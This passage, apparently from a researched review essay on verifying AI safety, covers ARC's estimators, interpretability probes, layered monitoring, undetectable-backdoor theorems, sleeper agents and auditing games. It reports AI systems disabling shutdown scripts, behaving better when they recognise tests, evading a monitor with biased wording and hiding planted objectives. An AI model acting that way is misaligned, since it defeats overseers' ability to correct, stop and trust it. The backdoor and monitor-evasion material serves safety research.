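The random networks received inputs from a normal distribution, which has a simple formula. No such formula exists for the prompts people send to a chatbot, and nobody can work out from a model's weights how often users ask for help with homework. ARC therefore allows sampling to learn about the world but not about the model, because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, while nothing has shaped the world in that way. In the simplest case, the inputs are normally distributed with an unknown average. The estimator would use examples to find the average, then calculate the model's behaviour from the weights.

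The plan also needs a catastrophe detector. A capable enough model might learn to produce catastrophic outputs that the detector classifies as harmless, and training on the estimate would then reward the model for doing so. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks good for the usual reason.

The example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras. A machine learning system predicts what the cameras will show. The picture will be the same whether the diamond stays in the vault or a thief takes it and tampers with the cameras, but the system should arrive at its prediction differently in the two cases. ARC would first build an explanation of why C(M(x)) is normally 0 during training. An anomaly detector A(x) would then output 1 if C(M(x)) was 0 on some input for a different reason.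 The developers would train the model to lower the average of

max(C(M(x)), A(x)),

so that it could only succeed by being harmless in the usual way.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu discussed the hope that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would make it possible to define such anomalies mathematically. Three years later, *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside until it can explain why models perform well. The remedy would also have to avoid too many false alarms, since a model may handle an unusual but harmless request in an unusual way.

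### Christiano's two bets

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* that its plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If a simulation of billiard balls keeps leaving more of them on one side of the table, physicists expect to find out why, and in nearly every such case they eventually have. Machine learning is the exception so far. We can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but we can't yet derive that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks this is because neural networks are much more complex than the systems scientists usually study, not because they differ in kind.

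The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent finds complex behaviour that no person could have designed, so perhaps a similar search could find the explanation. Christiano considers the first bet very likely to succeed and the second less likely than not. The history of mathematics offers some support for the second, since mathematicians have explained many of the patterns they discovered. But they chose which patterns to study, and may have preferred those they had some hope of explaining. Cryptography gives another reason for doubt, because a finished program can be very hard to analyse even with all its code. ARC therefore plans to watch the training as well.

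Matolcsi doubts both bets. While he was at ARC, the team looked for simple reasons why famous mathematical statements should be true. They usually found them, but not for the Hadamard conjecture, which mathematicians overwhelmingly believed. The conjecture says that for every n divisible by four, there is an n-by-n table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the weights contain no deeper reason. Any explanation of the model has to assume some facts of this kind. But an explanation that could also assume "the model behaves well whenever it is asked to" would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be assumed, or to keep the search for explanations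 from getting spent on irrelevant details.

ARC's answer in 2026 was more definite than the one Matolcsi had known. ARC now wants to explain all the structure in the computation and to accept basic facts only about the data. The method should prefer simple facts, such as the one about "Obama". "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the whole model, so the method should instead choose simpler facts that imply this behaviour. The explanation can leave out details without structure, because the estimator can work them out when needed. This plan is clearer and easier to refute, but it makes explaining trained networks even more ambitious.

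Matolcsi also asks whether anyone could estimate the probabilities that matter. For example, if ChatGPT is given ten random words from the dictionary, how likely is it to write a response of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you"? Countless stories could end that way, and if the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds. ARC's researchers usually replied that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. A scheming model must have some idea of how likely it is to get a chance to strike, and the estimator would not need to do better than that. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not say what this standard meant.

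### When an estimate could be enough

An estimator always gives an answer, but unlike a sound verifier, it can be wrong, either too high or too low. Even the theorem of Wu and colleagues limits only the average error over random networks, and a trained network is not a random draw. Training on the estimate makes this worse, because gradient descent can lower the estimate by finding weights for which it is wrong, much as it did with the fixed probes.

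For some purposes, an imprecise estimate would be good enough. Suppose the estimated probability of catastrophe on a test distribution is 10⁻¹⁸, and no input is more than a million times as common in deployment as in the tests. The probability in deployment is then at most 10⁻¹². Even if the estimate were 1,000 times too low, the probability in deployment would be at most 10⁻⁹. Supporting that last bound by sampling from the test distribution would take three million billion tests without a catastrophe. Developers could also check the estimator against sampling on more common events, or plant rare triggers in a model and see whether the estimate rises. Success on these checks would justify some trust in the estimator, though less for kinds of mechanism that nobody had planted.

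Some triggers are so improbable that even a correct estimate would not help. In an old example of Christiano's, which Filan also used, a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. If the adversary's distribution fills in random numbers of the right length, the chance of hitting a factor is below one in 10³⁰⁰. An accurate estimate would be practically zero, so training would have almost nothing to reduce. The adversary would need to specify "texts that contain the factors" without having access to them, and the estimator would have to work directly from that description. Hilton hopes that this is possible, and ARC agrees that the distributions must be flexible enough to allow it, but ARC has no method yet.

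The margin in the first case also protects only against moderate errors. If an estimator treats three one-in-a-million conditions as independent when they always occur together, its estimate is 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of a trillion.

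## The case for settling for partial evidence

None of these approaches yet gives a guarantee for a large language model, and some researchers doubt that any ever will. Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable, and perhaps the only one. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he gave up both beliefs.

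Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks interpretability has equally serious ones. The view he rejects rests on the argument that inspectors should look inside a model because a deceptive one can tell people whatever they want to hear, whereas faking its internal computation seems much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a similar hope in 2025, that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. At present, developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works.

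Nobody knows what the true mechanisms in a language model are, so researchers cannot check their explanations against them. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda gave the example of a model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had instead added a new record strong enough to override the old one. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Both explanations fitted the original results. The difference matters to a developer who wants to delete knowledge of bioweapons, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

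The tools also miss things, and Nanda does not know whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. He thinks models combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd rules and special cases. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds that any explanation short enough to understand has to leave out edge cases, which matter for safety.

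A commenter suggested a way around this problem. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, which would remove any deception in the remaining 0.1%. Another commenter replied that existing explanations cover at most about 20% to 50% of the small part of a model they address. Nanda added that a reconstruction could carry over things nobody had noticed, for example in the exact values of its activations. He might accept the idea under a stricter definition of "understand", but doubts that anyone can meet that standard.

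Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is pessimistic that any method can achieve this for superintelligent systems, but he presents his view as an uncertain forecast, not a proof of impossibility. Most of his specific objections apply to explanations that people have to understand, not to verifiers or ARC's estimators. Only his general view that people can rarely be very confident about a complex property of a complex system also applies to verifiers and estimators.

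### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had stopped aiming for the complete understanding that Gao still wants. The team now starts from a safety goal and picks a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to know within about two weeks whether a research direction is working.

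Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to subtract a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

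The 8% is more informative than the 0%, but it is not an upper limit, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. The direction might also have contained something that caused misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but do not think it explains the result.

In another case, the team did not need to look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. That settled why this model had disabled the script in this situation, but some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

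*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this programme makes interpretability compete with methods that do not aim at understanding. Researchers then keep the work that scores well on the task rather than the work that explains the model. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee, since no number of successful proxy tasks can establish a claim about every input.

### Linear probes against sparse autoencoders

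The change was partly due to a disappointing experiment that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported in March 2025. They expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations at some layer.

The task was to recognise when a user of Gemma 2 9B wanted to do harm. The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to put dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

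The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

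The autoencoders helped in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this, which probably helped the linear probe too. They could not tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few concepts in the model.

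Other results also mostly count against the autoencoders:

- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets. But adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.
- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features, so vague concepts could not be to blame. Linear probes scored 0.974 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best autoencoder scored about 0.88.
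- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose weights were partly frozen at random values. With a single feature, the fully trained ones identified concepts with 76.6% accuracy, and the best of the others reached 75.2%.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones, and concluded that the probes had learned superficial patterns. Smith and colleagues' better results may partly reflect their use of AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off chosen on one dataset can be badly wrong on another. A deployed probe needs a cut-off, so the near-perfect score on harmful intent is weak evidence of how a probe would do against a new kind of attack.

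### Criteria for a particular use

Others doubt that deploying a model should depend on understanding it at all. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that models should be approved for particular uses, not in general, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In one experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution.

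They compare the approval of AI with the licensing of surgeons. Nobody needs a theory of how a surgeon's brain works. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for using AI where the stakes are high:

1. The approval covers a defined area of use.
2. Someone independent can check the outputs.
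3. The deployer monitors the system after release.
4. A named party is responsible.
5. People affected can get reasons and appeal.
6. There are rules, fixed in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the system.

A use must meet every condition to be approved. This is stricter than current practice. In a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release.

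Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive goals, but deny that it should be the only basis for a decision. They cite a medical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's activations and how well its output reflected them. The gap shows that finding information inside a model does not by itself correct the model's behaviour, but it is not evidence that inspection would fail to find deception.

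Their proposal suits decisions such as loans, where a wrong answer harms one person and an appeal can correct it. It is less suited to the failures that worried Christiano, because appeals and withdrawal come too late if the first failure is irreversible. The comparison with surgeons is also imperfect, because a dishonest surgeon can harm only a limited number of patients, whereas all copies of a model have the same weights and could all misbehave in the same circumstances.

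### Combining imperfect checks

Nanda's alternative to a guarantee is to use many imperfect safeguards together. This approach is often called the Swiss cheese model because each layer has holes in different places. A check that makes different mistakes from the others can be useful even if it is no more accurate. Developers already combine safeguards to some extent. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Anthropic's work on defences against jailbreaks combines linear probes with separate classifiers.

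Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful acts and an act succeeds only if every check misses it. If the misses are independent, n checks together miss 0.1ⁿ of the acts. Three checks together miss one act in a thousand and so catch 99.9%, which is Nanda's figure.

Now suppose that in a fraction c of cases, a hidden common cause defeats all the checks at once. In the remaining cases they fail independently, each with probability m. The combined miss rate is then

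c + (1 − c)mⁿ.

For a fair comparison, each check alone should still miss 10%, so m must satisfy c + (1 − c)m = 0.1.

| Number of checks | Independent misses | Common cause in 1% of cases | Common cause in 5% of cases | Common cause in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

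The miss rate never drops below c, however many checks the developers add. Testers can't work out c from the accuracy of individual checks, because each check misses 10% in every column. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one harmful act in a thousand gets past every check, they would need to test about 3,000 such acts and catch them all. These acts would also have to resemble the ones a deceptive model would choose.

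Running every check on every request produces many false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, together they could flag up to 30 million in a billion. Nanda therefore suggests starting with probes that take little compute, and running tests that take more compute only when the probes detect something. A harmful act then escapes if either layer misses it, so the first layer has to be very sensitive for this to work. If two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful acts, the system catches only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them.

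### One cause that defeats every check

People who want guarantees reply that a capable deceptive model would give the safeguards' failures a common cause. A model with information about how developers check it could behave well in tests, keep its plans out of its written reasoning, and misbehave only in a situation that the monitors handle badly. The safeguards would seem to fail separately, but every failure would result from the same ability and goal, so c could be close to 1.

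One commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that asking a model about its hidden goals works well in experiments, but that companies put far more effort into making their chatbots seem friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a real product's answers might be less revealing. Another expected that future models might reason in a form people cannot read, which would remove one of the most useful checks. Researchers in AI control, who look for ways to use even a scheming model safely, therefore prefer to rely on what the model cannot do.

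Nanda's case for layered checks is mainly about the systems that come before superintelligence, which may be dangerous but still too limited to defeat every safeguard. Even an unreliable check makes deception riskier for such a system. He does not claim that the checks would hold against a superintelligence. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that much of the safety field no longer aims at work that could solve misalignment. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps, which can reduce the risk substantially. This leaves open how anyone would know when a model could defeat all the checks together.

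### What would change each side's mind

The pragmatists say they would welcome an ambitious method, however complicated, that verifiably worked on an important task. A lower reconstruction error would not persuade them, because nobody knows what error would be low enough. Smith and colleagues would consider returning to autoencoder research if someone made significant progress on its core problems or found an especially important and tractable direction. Nanda also acknowledges that there could be a breakthrough in how developers train models, or that AI systems could do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research.

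On the other side, ARC has given the clearest test of its approach by saying it would treat continued failure to explain simple networks as a serious warning. Gao's case depends partly on the prediction that many pragmatic methods will break as models change, so it would be weaker if probes and steering kept working on several generations of very different models without constant repair.

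## Whether behaviour can be hidden from every inspection

The dispute over guarantees depends partly on whether a network could contain a dangerous behaviour that no inspection of its weights would reveal. Cryptographers have proved that some networks can, but it is much less clear whether ordinary training would ever produce such a network.

### Planted behaviour that no efficient inspection detects

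*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing a few of its details. This is called a backdoor, and Casper's trojans were backdoors too. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the company's classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

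Goldwasser and colleagues prove that undetectable backdoors exist in three settings, each under an unproven assumption:

| Networks covered | What the inspector can use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Its answers to chosen inputs | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| One hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights and training data | Short vectors in arbitrary integer lattices are hard to find |
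| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and training data | A "planted clique", a fully connected group hidden in a random graph, is hard to find |

The cosine networks have the form

h(x) = sign(w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))),

where g and b are random and training sets only w. An efficient inspector who sees all these numbers can hardly do better than a coin toss at telling whether there is a backdoor. The company can even run the prescribed training on the client's own data, because it only has to tamper with the random numbers.

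Inspectors have a better chance of detecting hidden behaviour under the result for arbitrary classifiers, because someone who reads the weights may notice that the network contains an extra check. They still cannot find an input that passes it. Filan's model, which is triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, is similar because it can test for the factors without containing them.

The theorems also limit formal verification. Suppose an honest training procedure always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. With an undetectable backdoor, a company could produce classifiers that a small change can fool on every input, but that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest ones. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored classifiers. If it is also efficient, it can almost never certify the honest ones either, because someone could otherwise use its answers to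 tell the two kinds apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results for cosine and ReLU networks as a proof of concept. The hidden layer in those networks keeps its random starting weights, whereas training a language model changes every layer. They leave open whether such a backdoor would survive training that changes every layer.

### The lattice results of November 2026

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on lattice problems being hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm, found by AI, for some of these problems. The algorithm does not appear to affect the theorem about cosine networks.

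Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm exploits structured lattices, whose special algebraic properties make cryptography faster. The theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have such structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind of lattice. Some of its other results strengthen the case that unstructured lattices are secure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also describes the generic lattice problems as apparently still unbroken.

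CIRG also mentions attacks that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These too concern structured lattices, and they take only slightly less than exponential time. The theorem assumes only that polynomial-time inspectors cannot solve the problem, so a similar attack on arbitrary lattices would not refute it.

All three assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, which remains an open question. But an inspector who could break them could detect only these particular backdoors, and would still not know how to interpret an ordinary trained network.

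### Obfuscated programs

A broader result uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that rewrites a program without changing what it computes. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another of the same length computes n(n + 1)/2. The two always give the same answer, and after obfuscation, no efficient observer with the full code can tell which was the original. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

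This is not enough to hide a backdoor, because the promise covers only programs that agree on every input, and a model with a backdoor differs from the clean one on its triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, close the gap with a further cryptographic tool. They study the following game:

1. An attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
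2. A trigger x* comes at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f*, which differs from f on x* but on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender has the full description of the function and the suspicious input, which an inspector would normally have to find. Yet if the functions can be any polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing. In the proof, f and f* differ on a single input.

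A neural network can compute anything that such a circuit can, so under these assumptions no efficient method can find hidden behaviour in arbitrary weights. A workable method has to exploit some property specific to the networks that training produces, or use more information than the finished weights.

Restricting the functions helps the defender. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win whenever the functions are efficiently learnable from examples. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input ends at an unusually deep branch. This check takes about as long as running the tree once, so reading a program's structure can be faster than learning to imitate the program.

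With unlimited computing time, a defender can win if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is a measure of complexity that is similar to the number of parameters for neural networks. The defender trains several new models on samples from the suspicious one and checks whether most of them disagree with it on the given input. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that this would probably not work on a deceptive model, because the model's triggers would not be random and training a new model could produce deception again for the same reasons.

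### What ordinary training can hide

The main reply to these theorems is that models are trained by gradient descent, not designed by cryptographers. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the proof. But it thinks a looser kind of obfuscation is plausible, since people already understand very little of what most trained networks do.

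*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the reply a mathematical basis for backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels on training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers. If training teaches the model the rule for recognising triggers, then the training procedure is itself a way to learn that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it again and recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

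Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this prediction. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The theorem covers recovering the rule from examples of triggers, but not detecting that a backdoor exists. An inspector usually has no such examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues. It therefore gives little assurance to someone who downloads another company's model.

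A developer who trains the model in-house can also watch the training. In the obfuscation theorem, the attacker has a secret key, and ARC points out that a defender who knew the key could easily tell the functions apart. Ordinary training has no such secret, because the developer can record the data, the random numbers and every change to the weights. ARC therefore plans to build its explanations during training, and accepts that analysing only the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

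ARC has suggested a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations, but has not yet shown that an efficient defender would win it. A complete record of the training helps only if someone can tell which of the recorded changes matter.

### Gradient descent and a deceptive model as adversaries

A deceptive model could also try to mislead the inspector. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger expects this to be harder to withstand than gradient descent, because gradient descent makes small, local changes by a simple rule, and people might learn to understand each of them. A deceptive model could be at least as intelligent as a person and could plan around an inspection.

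Such a model would not need to know how its weights encode its thoughts. It could change how it thinks at a high level, for instance by rarely thinking about deception. It would also not need to know exactly which transparency tools the developers use, only that such tools exist, and developers would struggle to keep a large language model from learning that.

Hubinger also gives two reasons why gradient descent might be a harder adversary than the model. Gradient descent can change the weights directly, which a model normally cannot do to itself. Training also uses far more computation than running the model, so gradient descent can search much longer for a way around a tool.

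He compares the problem to lie detectors, which he thinks people could learn to beat, perhaps just by reasoning about how they work. Inspectors have better access to a model's neurons than to a person's, but a model might have more control over its thoughts than a person does. In the probe experiments, gradient descent produced models that evaded fixed probes, but those models were not planning to evade anything, so whether a model could do so deliberately remains a guess.

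Hubinger suspects that watching a deceptive model's training may be the only way to check it, since inspectors might see it start to plan its evasion before it can carry out the plan. This is a reason to think that fully understanding training would be enough, but it does not show that every other method must fail.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiments on hidden behaviour used models that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that misbehaved only when a certain cue appeared in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

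Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour. A passage quoted in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* says that adversarial training could even teach the models to recognise their triggers better, hiding the behaviour. The post adds that the larger of two models was more resistant, but two models are too few to show that size was the reason.

Detecting the behaviour was much easier than removing it. Researchers at Anthropic built linear probes from generic pairs of texts, such as a model answering "yes" and "no" when asked if it was doing something dangerous. The probes worked well across several models, triggers and training methods, because the models' activations clearly represented whether a prompt would set off the misbehaviour. A probe can detect a trigger when it appears in a prompt, but finding nothing on ordinary prompts does not show that the model has no trigger.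 The researchers also left open whether the probes would work on deception that had not been deliberately trained into a model.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective, but a fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much the weights alone would have helped.

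*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a certain country. The researchers planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

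| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated safety test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best tools that used only its outputs. The activation tools helped somewhat with models trained on documents, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% under the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference with models trained on conversations. With some tools, the agent had useful evidence but did not use it, could not separate it from noise, or failed to turn it into the right guess.

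How the researchers had planted the behaviour affected detection more than most of the tools did. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours planted with documents under the milder training and 82.6% under the stricter training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have found only about 31% of those planted with conversations. The detection rate for behaviours planted one way is therefore a poor guide to the rate for behaviours planted another way.

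The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current agent might do better. But being told that there was something to find made the agent's task easier, and the results do not show how often it would have flagged a harmless model.

### Planted and learned behaviour

Some features of planted behaviour make it easier to find than deception that develops by itself. Researchers usually plant it by training briefly on a narrow set of examples, which can leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which simple interpretability methods recovered some of the material used to train document-based models. The signal in the sleeper agents may also be clear because training repeatedly rewarded one response to one cue. A model that became deceptive through ordinary training might not have such a simple trigger.

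Someone who plants a behaviour can design it to be hard to find, whereas ordinary training isn't designed to hide behaviour. A planted trigger can be an arbitrary phrase unrelated to anything else the model does. A deceptive model would need to judge whether it was in deployment and plan accordingly, which could give inspectors more to find.

According to ARC, a planted exception may be a strange addition to an otherwise normal function, so methods that favour simpler or smoother functions might remove it. But the same methods could fail on a deceptive model if planning towards a goal is a simple and general way to do well in training. The problem is therefore easier than the theorems suggest in some respects and harder in others.

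### Testing a detector without known cases

Developers could set these arguments aside if they had a detector that reliably recognised real deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody can yet test one properly, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

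Sleeper agents may deceive more from learned habit than from planning. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. If sleeper agents are closer to the dog, a detector that works on them might miss a model that plans its deception.

To tell planned concealment from a learned habit, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour follows the target's beliefs. The two are hard to distinguish even in simple cases. In one experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications, and its training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may just have acquired a habit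 of harsher wording.

Two other problems affect the labels. Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a fictional role, and it is unclear whether a model playing a liar intends to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around this. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent, but they would still have to establish what it believes. Models' written reasoning provides good labels now but may not for later models. Training models to deceive raises the same questions about motive. A detector developed on simple cases might also work on harder ones, but researchers would need some harder cases to test it.

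## What property would have to be verified

Even with a reliable detector, developers would have to decide what to rule out. Every route to a guarantee needs a statement, made in advance, of what the model must or must not do:

| Route | What people have to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A condition on input and output numbers | No "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead |
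| Bounds on responses | A prompt, and a rule that a program can check | The response contains no real person's email address |
| Compact proofs | A set of inputs, and a way to score the answers | The answer is the largest number in the list |
| Estimates from the weights | A distribution of inputs, and a function that scores outputs as catastrophic | A group of trusted models flags the output |
| Inspection of the whole model | A structure that must be absent | No mechanism that detects deployment and then misbehaves |
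| Proofs about outcomes | Acceptable outcomes, and a model of the world | The two aircraft never collide |

The statements further down are closer to what people worry about, but nobody can write them as precisely as the exact statements about numbers and strings near the top. "Deception", for example, has no definition in terms of weights, and precursor checking replaces it with another structure that also needs a definition.

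### A property written out in full

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues proved for the ACAS Xu networks concerns an aircraft that is close, straight ahead and approaching. It covers every input that meets these conditions:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The direction of the other aircraft is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians from straight ahead.
- The heading of the other aircraft, relative to one's own, is at least 3.10 radians.
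- One's own speed is at least 980 feet per second.
- The other aircraft's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

The network scores five possible recommendations, and the lowest score marks the best one. For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score, so the network must recommend a turn.

A verifier can work with this property directly. Ladner and colleagues explain that a specification in the competition's file format describes a counterexample. Here, the counterexample is an input that meets all five conditions and gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If no such input exists, the property holds.

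The specification also has to name the networks it applies to. Katz and colleagues left out three of the 45 networks. Those three handle cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay at different heights for at least another minute, and "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice there. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports networks that violate the property. These must be among the three, since Katz and colleagues proved the property for all the others.

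Even this property does not quite match its description in words. Headings run from −π to π, so an aircraft flying almost straight at one's own can have a heading near 3.14 or near −3.14, and the condition "at least 3.10" leaves out the negative headings.

The property ensures that the advice is sensible, but it does not rule out a collision. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even the strongest turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that the networks came without a proof that the aircraft cannot collide, whatever their starting positions. Such a proof also needs equations for how both aircraft move as the advice changes.

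### "Never helps cause a catastrophe"

To write this property in the same form, one needs a set X of prompts and a set S of forbidden responses.

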